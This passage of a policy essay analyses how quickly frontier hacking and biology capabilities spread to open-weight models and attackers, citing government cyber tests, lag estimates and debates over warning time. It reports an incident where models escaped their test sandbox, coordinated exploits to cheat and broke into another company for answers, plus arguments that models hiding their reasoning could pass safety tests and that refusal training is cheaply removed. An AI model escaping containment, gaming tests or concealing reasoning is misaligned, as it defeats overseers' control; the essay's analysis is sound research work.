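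Theft could shorten this delay further. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, states or major terrorist groups may try to steal the weights of highly capable models. A thief who stole a model before its release would have it before the public knew what it could do. States are the most likely to succeed and to have the computers needed to run a stolen model.

Dangerous capabilities can reach the most people when a developer releases a model's weights. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can undo this with further training at little cost. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they adapt a model to their own purposes. Licences that forbid misuse are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly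 used its models anyway.

### How researchers measure the lag

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, researchers test an open-weight model, find the earlier closed model it matches, and subtract one release date from the other. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That falls between GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), both released in mid-November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind.

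The scores are uncertain, though, and a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in release date. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, released eight months before Kimi K2.6, and GPT-5.5, released three days after it.

Another method is to pick a score and compare the dates when a closed and an open model first reached it. The online analysis *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview and the open-weight DeepSeek R1, which reached the same threshold 4.3 months apart. It also raises the question of which date to assign to the gap, because o1-preview came out in September 2024 but the gap was unknown until R1 caught up. Any such lag can be measured only after an open model catches up, so governments have to assume that the lag behind today's best closed models will resemble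 the last few.

### What the tests show about hacking

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its cyber ranges, which test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. It put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025.

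In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used Epoch AI's cyber index and found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was at the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. The table compares these results with AISI's latest, from December.

| Test | Open-weight model | What it matched | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short tasks, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
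| Short tasks, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones range, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones range, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October | GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |
| New ranges, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

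The lag was longer on the range than on the short tasks. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks, and because a model can stall on a range either because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. The headline figure of 4 to 7 months is for the best open model at the time, whose lag is the one that matters because attackers can choose whichever model is best. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on The Last Ones.

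For general ability, open models have recently been a little closer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. More recently, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag varies a lot by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

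In 2024 Epoch AI reported lags of 5 to 22 months depending on the task, as Özcan and colleagues note, so the recent lags are near or below the bottom of that range. But open models may be no closer to the frontier in skill. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for hacking time horizons has also fallen, from 8 months to 4.7. The middle of the older range, 8 months, is one doubling at the older rate, and the middle of the newer range, 5.5 months, is about 1.2 doublings at the newer rate. On this rough calculation, open models are still about one doubling behind, and the lag has shortened because open and leading models are both improving faster. If AI research continues to speed up everywhere, the lag could shrink further without open developers gaining any ground.

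### Kimi K3 and the missing exploits

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model and found its cyber capabilities better than GLM-5.2's but well below those of the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

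| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | – |
| Full control of the target on ExploitBench, of 41 flaws | – | 0 | 20 on average |

ExploitBench gives a model known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 made partial progress but never reached the most serious outcome, being able to run any code on the target.

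The lag in these results depends heavily on what counts as a match. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. By average number of steps completed, Kimi K3 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was over five months old. It had not caught up on ExploitBench's most serious outcome. The shortest lag may be the most relevant to crime, because an attacker who can try many targets and needs only one success should care most about whether a model can ever finish. Someone planning a single attack on a particular power grid would need a much more reliable model.

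Distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at exploits. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a rival that trained on Claude's answers would collect few examples of this skill. CAISI's earlier tests of Kimi K2 Thinking fit that explanation. The model scored fairly close to GPT-5 on a software engineering test (56 to 63) but far below it on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges (40 to 73.5). If the explanation is right, safeguards on closed models slow the spread of a dangerous skill as well as its misuse.

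Any such protection seems temporary. By the autumn, GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, as Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. Developers of open-weight models may also be able to train their models in these skills directly, since a computer can check whether an exploit works.

### From Claude Mythos 5 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of the gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it with a model that Anthropic released in June to approved users only. AISI chose Mythos 5 to represent the leading closed models in June, although Anthropic now has stronger ones.

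The new ranges have better security than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the easiest, Doing Life, as a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. In a more advanced version, it starts outside with no login details, although AISI left a vulnerable website for it to find. The hardest range was Zero Energy.

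| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Mythos 5 came out in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about five months later, in November. The lag is about four and a half months if counted to October, when Moonshot began offering the model through its own servers. November is the better end date for D, because until then Moonshot could still monitor or ban users. In practice, the difference between access through Moonshot's servers and access to the weights was small, because Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, so there were no refusals to remove.

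The month Mythos 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). By November, anyone abroad could download a model that did about as well on these ranges.

AISI concluded that the gap between closed and open-weight models had "broadly held" since July. The capabilities that spread are now much more dangerous, because open models have caught up with the large advances of spring 2026. They have yet to match the next large advance, which let OpenAI's Astra models solve Zero Energy. Martin quotes the NCSC's view that the capabilities of today's best closed models are likely to reach open-weight models in 2027. Adding the gap of 4 to 7 months to 1 December, when AISI announced the Astra results, would put open models at Astra's level between April and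 July 2027. The estimate would be somewhat earlier if counted from the Astra models' release.

### How far to trust these figures

Measured lags can be too short because they start when a model becomes public. Developers often have stronger unreleased models, so a capability may be older than it looks, a point that Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* attributes to Epoch AI. For example, Anthropic had found the hacking ability of Mythos Preview by March, and Epoch AI considers Mythos 5 only a modest improvement on it. AISI did not test Mythos Preview on the new ranges, but if Kimi K3.1 Pro is also about as good as that model, the lag was nearer 8 months than 5. Most defenders could not have used the extra time, however, because they did not know about Mythos Preview until April.

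Other biases make the lag look too long. AISI did not tune the open models for its tests in July and thinks it slightly underestimated them, but an attacker can spend months adapting a downloaded model to a single purpose. The threshold method can also overstate the lag, because the first model to reach a score has often done so partly by luck. *How far behind are open models?* notes that if researchers test more closed models than open ones, a closed model is more likely to cross the threshold early by chance.

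Small samples can distort the estimated lag in either direction. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro could be noticeably better or worse than Mythos 5. Both models failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so that test does not show which was closer to succeeding. AISI also did not test Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to develop exploits, the skill that its predecessor most clearly lacked.

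Still, AISI and Epoch AI got similar answers using different tests and models. Governments can reasonably plan for hacking capabilities to spread from leading models to everyone in 4 to 7 months, and a cautious government would plan for 4.

### Biology

These cyber figures don't measure how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its tests. Getting a comparable figure for biology would require running open models on the same biology tests as earlier closed ones.

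General ability is a rough proxy for dangerous capability. OpenAI's o3, which matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025, scored 147 on the Epoch AI index. Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, scored 148 nine months later. If knowledge of virology improves in step with general ability, a model that matches o3 on virology has been available to everyone since about January 2026. That is a big assumption, because developers can leave dangerous biology out of a model's training data, and closed models' filters may keep it out of the outputs that others train on.

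Specialised biology models could spread faster than chatbots because they can take far less computing power to train. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power of GPT-3, from the same year. A university laboratory might therefore develop a dangerous biological capability before any large company does and publish it straight away, so the lag would be close to zero. With either kind of model, the materials and hands-on skill would spread more slowly than the knowledge.

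### Running a model, in a data centre or at home

The largest open-weight models need powerful servers, but attackers can rent those. In July AISI estimated that one long attempt at a cyber range would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Real costs may differ, because AISI ran the open models through other companies' servers.

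Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42 each, according to Martin, not counting failed attempts. At 3 successes in 10 attempts, and if failed attempts cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 for each network taken over. Even an individual could afford that.

Running a model at home matters mainly to attackers who want to avoid being noticed by a hosting company. Epoch AI's data allow a rough estimate of how long leading capabilities take to reach home computers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash is the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that takes up about 18 gigabytes when compressed and fits on one high-end gaming graphics card. Flash scored 145 in February 2026, a score o3 had passed in April 2025. The lag to home computers was therefore at least ten months, about twice the recent lag to open weights.

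If the same delay holds for hacking, home computers could run a model with the skills of Mythos 5 in April 2027 at the earliest. This estimate is much weaker than AISI's because it is based on one small model and a general index. Small models may also do worse on long attacks than their scores suggest, and compression can weaken them further.

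## Why available capability is not used at once

In 2026, criminals seem to have taken two to eight months to turn freely available AI models into a noticeable rise in cyberattacks. This delay is the attacker lag, U − D, for ordinary crime. Nobody has yet used AI to kill thousands of people, so the lag for that kind of attack has not ended and is much harder to estimate.

An AI model supplies only part of what an attack needs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) defines risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, where threat includes attackers' intentions as well as their capabilities. Attackers also have to pay for the attack, find people who can keep a secret, and practise until it works.

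The groups with the skill to cause catastrophic destruction are often not the ones that want to. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* attributes the small number of attacks on critical infrastructure to restraint by states, and warns that AI may soon let groups without that restraint carry out large, sophisticated attacks. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' goals but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. If both are right, AI most shortens the lag between capability and use for groups that already want to do serious harm but can't.

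### Aum Shinrikyo

In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and hundreds of millions of dollars, and its leaders wanted to kill on a large scale. It tried several times to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax but caused almost no harm. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 with sarin, a nerve agent, killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but the cult had hoped for far more deaths. Police raided its sites two days later.

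German chemists discovered sarin in 1938, and more than fifty years passed before a terrorist group killed anyone with it. The attacker lag can be that long when a weapon is hard to make and few groups want to use it.

Mouton and colleagues blame Aum's botulinum failure on a lack of knowledge, and this is where AI would have helped the group most. A secretive group could hardly ask outside specialists for advice, but it could have asked a model on its own computers without anyone finding out. AI would have helped less with the stages of an attack that depend on materials and hands-on skill, and it would not have stopped the leaders from rushing the work or the police from investigating. But Aum's scientists were more like the trained people whom current models can probably help than the beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial, so a similar group today would probably get further.

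### The case for a long window

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that AI will change the world slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and getting people to adopt those products. New methods can arrive suddenly, but most benefits and harms come only with adoption, which they expect to take decades.

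Electricity is a precedent for the delay between a capability becoming available and its widespread use. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, electric power had little visible effect on productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Even when a product is online for everyone, people still have to change their habits and learn what can go wrong. Progress is slower still where mistakes can cause serious harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could expand testing on real roads only as fast as safety allowed.

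Defenders adopt AI too. Google, for example, added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software for flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor think such tools often favour defenders, who can search their own systems and fix the flaws before attackers find them. They put less faith in training models to refuse harmful requests, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether a marketer or a fraudster sends it. They would rely mainly on measures that already work against attackers who don't use AI, such as email filters and, for biological weapons, checks on purchases.

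The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* replies that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this does not show AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

Much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes from caution, such as safety rules, privacy concerns and fear of the harm errors can cause. This caution restrains attackers less than businesses. Criminals have no regulator, and a failed break-in usually does them little harm, so they can learn by trial and error in a way that a car maker cannot. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument may not apply to some of the most skilled attackers.

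Defenders are often slow to adopt AI. Martin reported that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Companies have to meet legal requirements, explain automated decisions and fit new tools into old systems. If attackers adopt AI in months and defenders take years, slow adoption increases the danger.

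### The authors' position in November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor now put more weight on rapid progress in AI. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes the outlook of STABL, a research organisation they founded with Rishi Bommasani. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They treat bottlenecks such as clinical trials as problems to work on, and ask whether testing could be faster.

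They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. Like METR's results on tasks that need judgement, this suggests that the lag will be longer for biological attacks than for hacking.

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. That means D comes early, so safety depends on how slowly attackers act and how good the defences are. They accept this and call resilience the most neglected defence.

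### From "incremental" to a marked rise

Until recently, the evidence on hacking fitted the view that AI is adopted slowly. In July 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought together about fifty experts from government, industry and universities. According to its report *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), they broadly agreed that attackers' adoption of AI had been "incremental, not transformative". One participant said that criminals made plenty of money without AI and would not build new tools while the old ones worked. If that was the main reason for the delay, the delay would end once AI became the cheaper way to attack.

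Some attackers were already moving faster. By September 2025, Anthropic estimated that AI had carried out 80–90% of the steps in one state's hacking operation without direct human input, though people still approved the important decisions, according to Vectra AI's *How Threat Actors Turned AI Into a Weapon*.

Official warnings became more urgent the following summer. On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, said that advanced AI was likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months (Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs*, 2026). Software makers were soon fixing flaws at record rates, but as of 3 November experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

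Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) describes how attackers were using software designed for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their AI agents worked with tools that a typical attacker could already get, but the agents could search more quickly and thoroughly, at lower cost.

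Some of the attacks caused downtime, and others gave attackers access they could use later, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*. Martin adds that one of the tools was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission. The NCSC found the activity easy to detect and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of it, but warned that later tools might be harder to detect. Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that security companies were also tracking a rise.

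Similar signs appeared elsewhere. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count does not show how many. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning is better evidence of intent than of ability, because targeting a power company is much easier than cutting off the power.

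The largest theft of the autumn is weaker evidence of how quickly attackers adopt AI than it first appears. In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews, and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, the theft mainly shows that companies create new weaknesses when they adopt AI. The loss was over six times the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53, but calling the theft the first serious harm from AI-assisted hacking would be misleading.

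### Estimating the lag

Any estimate depends on when the necessary capability became available. The NCSC's reported findings do not identify the models that attackers used, so the table gives the time from each of several possible starting points to the beginning of September 2026.

| Starting point | Date | Months until the rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A state uses AI for most steps of an operation | September 2025 | 12 |
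| Moonshot releases Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 7 to 8 |
| Moonshot releases Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 4 to 5 |
| The Five Eyes issue their warning | June 2026 | 2 to 3 |
| Moonshot's planned date for Kimi K3's weights | July 2026 | 1 |

The first row measures how long a practice took to spread from a state to ordinary attackers, not the time between availability and use. The Five Eyes warning is only a rough marker, because no capability became available that day. Kimi K3 probably came too late to explain a rise that began in September. The two earlier Kimi models suggest a lag of about four to eight months, but if attackers needed something better than either, the lag could have been as short as two months. Around five months is a reasonable middle estimate for ordinary crime.

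Open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up with a hacking skill that first appears in a frontier model, and attackers lag by another two to eight months. Together, these delays put widespread criminal use 6 to 15 months after the skill first appears. Attackers who use resold access to closed models could be faster.

According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC had expected attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. The autumn attacks look like an early stage of this. The NCSC announced the rise almost three months after it began, so a government may not learn that the attacker lag has ended until well afterwards.

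### One success may be enough

These estimates describe crime, in which many people are looking for cheaper ways to make money. A catastrophe might need only one group to succeed, and that group could be much faster than average. If N groups or individuals each have a probability p of succeeding in a given year, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

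If ten would-be attackers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. With a thousand attackers, it rises to 63%. The spread of a capability can therefore create a large risk even if nearly everyone who tries to use it fails.

People who are less worried reply that few people would attempt a catastrophic attack. Terrorists attempted few biological attacks in the 50 years of records that Mouton and colleagues cite, and none killed thousands of people. Information about biological weapons has long been available online, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. If easier access to information were enough, the internet should already have led to many more attacks.

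This is good evidence that few people have seriously tried. It is much weaker evidence about how many would succeed with expert help, because past attackers rarely had any. Even if the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack had been as high as 6%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in fifty years. If attacks became easier, people who would once have given up might also try, which would raise N as well as p.

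Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that no past events are similar enough to be useful for calculating the probability of AI risks. They are criticizing people who give precise odds of disaster, but the lack of comparable events also limits how reassuring the historical record can be.

Governments should expect criminals to use new hacking capabilities within months. For biological weapons, the lag could be decades, as it was with sarin, or close to zero if a group like Aum is already trying to make them when a sufficiently capable model appears. Such a group would already have people, money and a laboratory, and might lack only the knowledge.

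## Whether the danger would be noticed in time

Recent warnings about dangerous hacking skills came only once a developer had, or suspected it had, a model with those skills. Warnings about biological weapons came earlier but were too cautious to give much idea of when the danger would arrive. Date F depends on how early such warnings come, and a late F shortens the window as much as fast diffusion does.

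A warning usually takes four steps. Someone tests a model for a dangerous capability, compares the result with a threshold, reports it, and persuades people who can act on it. If any step fails, the government recognizes the danger later, even if the developer already knows about it.

### What a test should measure

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, offers a way to judge whether a capability is dangerous. It uses "gate" for the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular attacker, and "ladder" for the skills, money, materials and other resources that bring the attacker closer to that point. A higher gate is harder to reach, but the harm is not necessarily worse.

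Every attacker already meets some of the requirements for an attack, and an AI model can help with some of the rest. It can explain how to enrich uranium, for example, but cannot supply the centrifuges. Suppose an attack has ten requirements, of which a novice meets two and a trained team meets eight. A model that provides two of the missing ones gives the team everything it needs but leaves the novice six short, although the model's test score is the same in both cases.

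CSIS therefore wants evaluators to name the harm, the attacker and what the attacker already has, and then to report which obstacle the model weakens, by how much, and which others remain. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. The 2025 laboratory trial found no significant effect on whether participants completed the laboratory work. The two results are compatible because writing a protocol is one step and carrying it out takes several more.

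The ladder is an illustration and can't be used as a measurement, because nobody has a full list of the steps in any attack, and failing at a single step can stop an attacker who can manage all the others. CSIS also points out that safe tests cannot fully reproduce an advanced laboratory or a classified network, so some steps will stay untested.

### Why measurement is getting harder

AI models are outgrowing the tests METR uses to measure their time horizons. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues found that the skills relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The problem had begun months earlier. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a METR note, reports that METR had only about 230 tasks, none of which took a person more than 30 hours. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, its score no longer shows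 how much more it can do. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, eventually included a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how wide the uncertainty became. Cotra reported in March that the model's 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 13 months of progress at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, so the model could have been well ahead of the trend or behind it.

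The choice of statistical method also affects the estimated time horizons. According to METR's note, reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* gives a more extreme example, for tasks that the model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. The initial estimate was 150 minutes, but Astra had reached the top of the scale on ten of the benchmarks. Adding ten hypothetical, harder benchmarks and assuming that Astra would fail them all cut the estimate to about 19 minutes, so the estimate depends mostly on how Astra would perform on tests that don't exist yet.

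Even an accurate time horizon can be misleading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some apparent leaps may be due to the scale rather than to changes in the models.

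In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgement. In one, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Kapoor welcomed the move towards open-ended tasks but said a full understanding would need much more work. Such tasks are probably slower to grade, and the grades depend on people's opinions.

METR has had a similar problem measuring how much AI speeds up software developers. According to its *February 2026 progress report*, many developers now run several AI agents at once, so time spent on one task no longer shows how much they get done. METR has been looking at alternatives, such as automatically analysing records of what the agents did.

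Tests can also raise false alarms. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark figures are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take about 18 months at the latest pace. Naam thinks the gap is growing.

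Naam's point is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of real work. It is a weaker objection to the cyber ranges, where the model either takes over the network or doesn't. But it could apply to the messy parts of a biological attack, since there is no safe way to test the whole task.

### Sudden jumps and unreleased models

Capabilities can rise sharply from one model to the next, which gives testers less chance to correct poor measurements in time. METR estimated that Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 5 hours. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, the estimate was 12 hours. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, and its successor succeeded in every run that finished.

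*The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) introduction to extinction risk (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), predicts more jumps like this. Its example is the board game Go, where AI went in about a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. It argues that human-level AI would likewise soon lead to superintelligence. Go is a better guide to hacking than to laboratory work, because it has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can practise millions of times.

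Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's biology tests would catch a step change in advance, and the ladder helps explain why. Graders may call a plan unworkable because of one remaining error, which the next model may fix. The low feasibility scores for Mythos 5.2 therefore don't show how far the next model is from a workable plan. Anthropic's exercise did find that the estimated time the model saved had nearly doubled in two months. But nobody can estimate from this when a model will become dangerous without knowing how much time it would have to save.

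Outsiders may also miss a capability because they have never seen the model. Anthropic knew about the hacking ability of Mythos Preview in March 2026, and most defenders heard of it in April. Christiano told Patel that people could have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. A test shortly before release would come too late for that danger.

### When developers "cannot rule out" danger

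Tests of AI models give uncertain results, so it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies, including Anthropic, added biology safeguards because they could not rule out danger.

This is a sensible precaution, and it moves F earlier. It is much less useful as a signal, because "we cannot rule it out" reflects the limits of the tests as much as the ability of the model. Anthropic first acted on this basis in May 2025 and was still doing so in September 2026, with far more capable models. A government that acted on the first statement would have gained well over a year on one that waited for more definite wording, which had still not come.

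### Warnings that people withhold or ignore

A developer can find a danger but leave others unable to judge it. For example, Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, though METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know roughly how much they cannot check, which is better than a report with undisclosed redactions.

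OpenAI had a warning in the summer of 2026 but did not do enough about it. On 21 July the company disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to get answers to the test. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, the trouble had begun weeks earlier, when models in training were mistakenly given impossible tasks and used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI noticed when this caused an outage. It patched the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used during the break-in.

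If that timeline is right, a better dangerous-capability evaluation would not have helped, because OpenAI already had evidence from its own computers of what its models would do and treated it as a fault to fix.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a harder version of this choice, because they usually know less than the developer and their decisions are harder to reverse. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

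A rule that covered only models trained with enormous computing power would miss a small, specialised biology model. A government could also rely on outdated evidence. RAND found that the chatbots of 2023 gave no significant help with planning an attack, but that result soon went out of date.

In the slack formula, a government that waits six months for stronger evidence moves its date F six months later and loses six months of slack. Whether the evidence is worth the lost slack depends on what the government would do with it. Waiting makes more sense before an expensive measure that would be hard to undo than before a cheap one that would be useful even if the alarm were false.

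One partial solution is to decide in advance how to respond to certain test results, which shortens the time needed to decide once a warning arrives. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 describing how they would manage risks as their models improved, though most such commitments were voluntary. Deciding in advance does not help if the test that should trigger the response is saturated, or if the company can dispute what the result means.

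### The argument that proof will come too late

Some researchers think that decisive evidence may not arrive in time. Geoffrey Irving was AISI's chief scientist and now holds the same post at Resolution. In a 2026 essay for *TIME*, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving puts the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at about 50%. Irving doesn't claim that this number is precise. It reflects several basic disagreements about AI that Irving expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. Irving concludes that governments have to act despite these disagreements, and that AI development should be paused now.

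Irving argues that an AI system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents (Newsroom America, *TIME Essay Warns of 50% Chance Superintelligent AI Kills Humanity*, 2026). All four are close to skills that companies deliberately train for. Concealment matters most for warning, because a model that can hide its reasoning can also appear safe when tested.

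In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI see a strong chance that nobody will know when dangerous AI is coming until it is too late for an international response. They compare this to 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons but could not have known that the first test was six years away.

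They support this with forecasters' track record. In 2021, the forecast on the site Metaculus was that the first truly general AI would arrive in 2049, but by 2023 that date had moved to 2033. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. These are striking errors, but some forecasters have made the opposite mistake and expected more progress in 2025 than occurred. The record is stronger evidence that forecast dates are unreliable than that they are always too late.

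The argument is most persuasive for loss of control, because the first conclusive evidence of the danger could be the catastrophe itself. Misuse is more likely to give some warning through smaller attacks, such as those in the autumn of 2026. But a biological attack may come without warning, because a group could work in secret and succeed at its first serious attempt.

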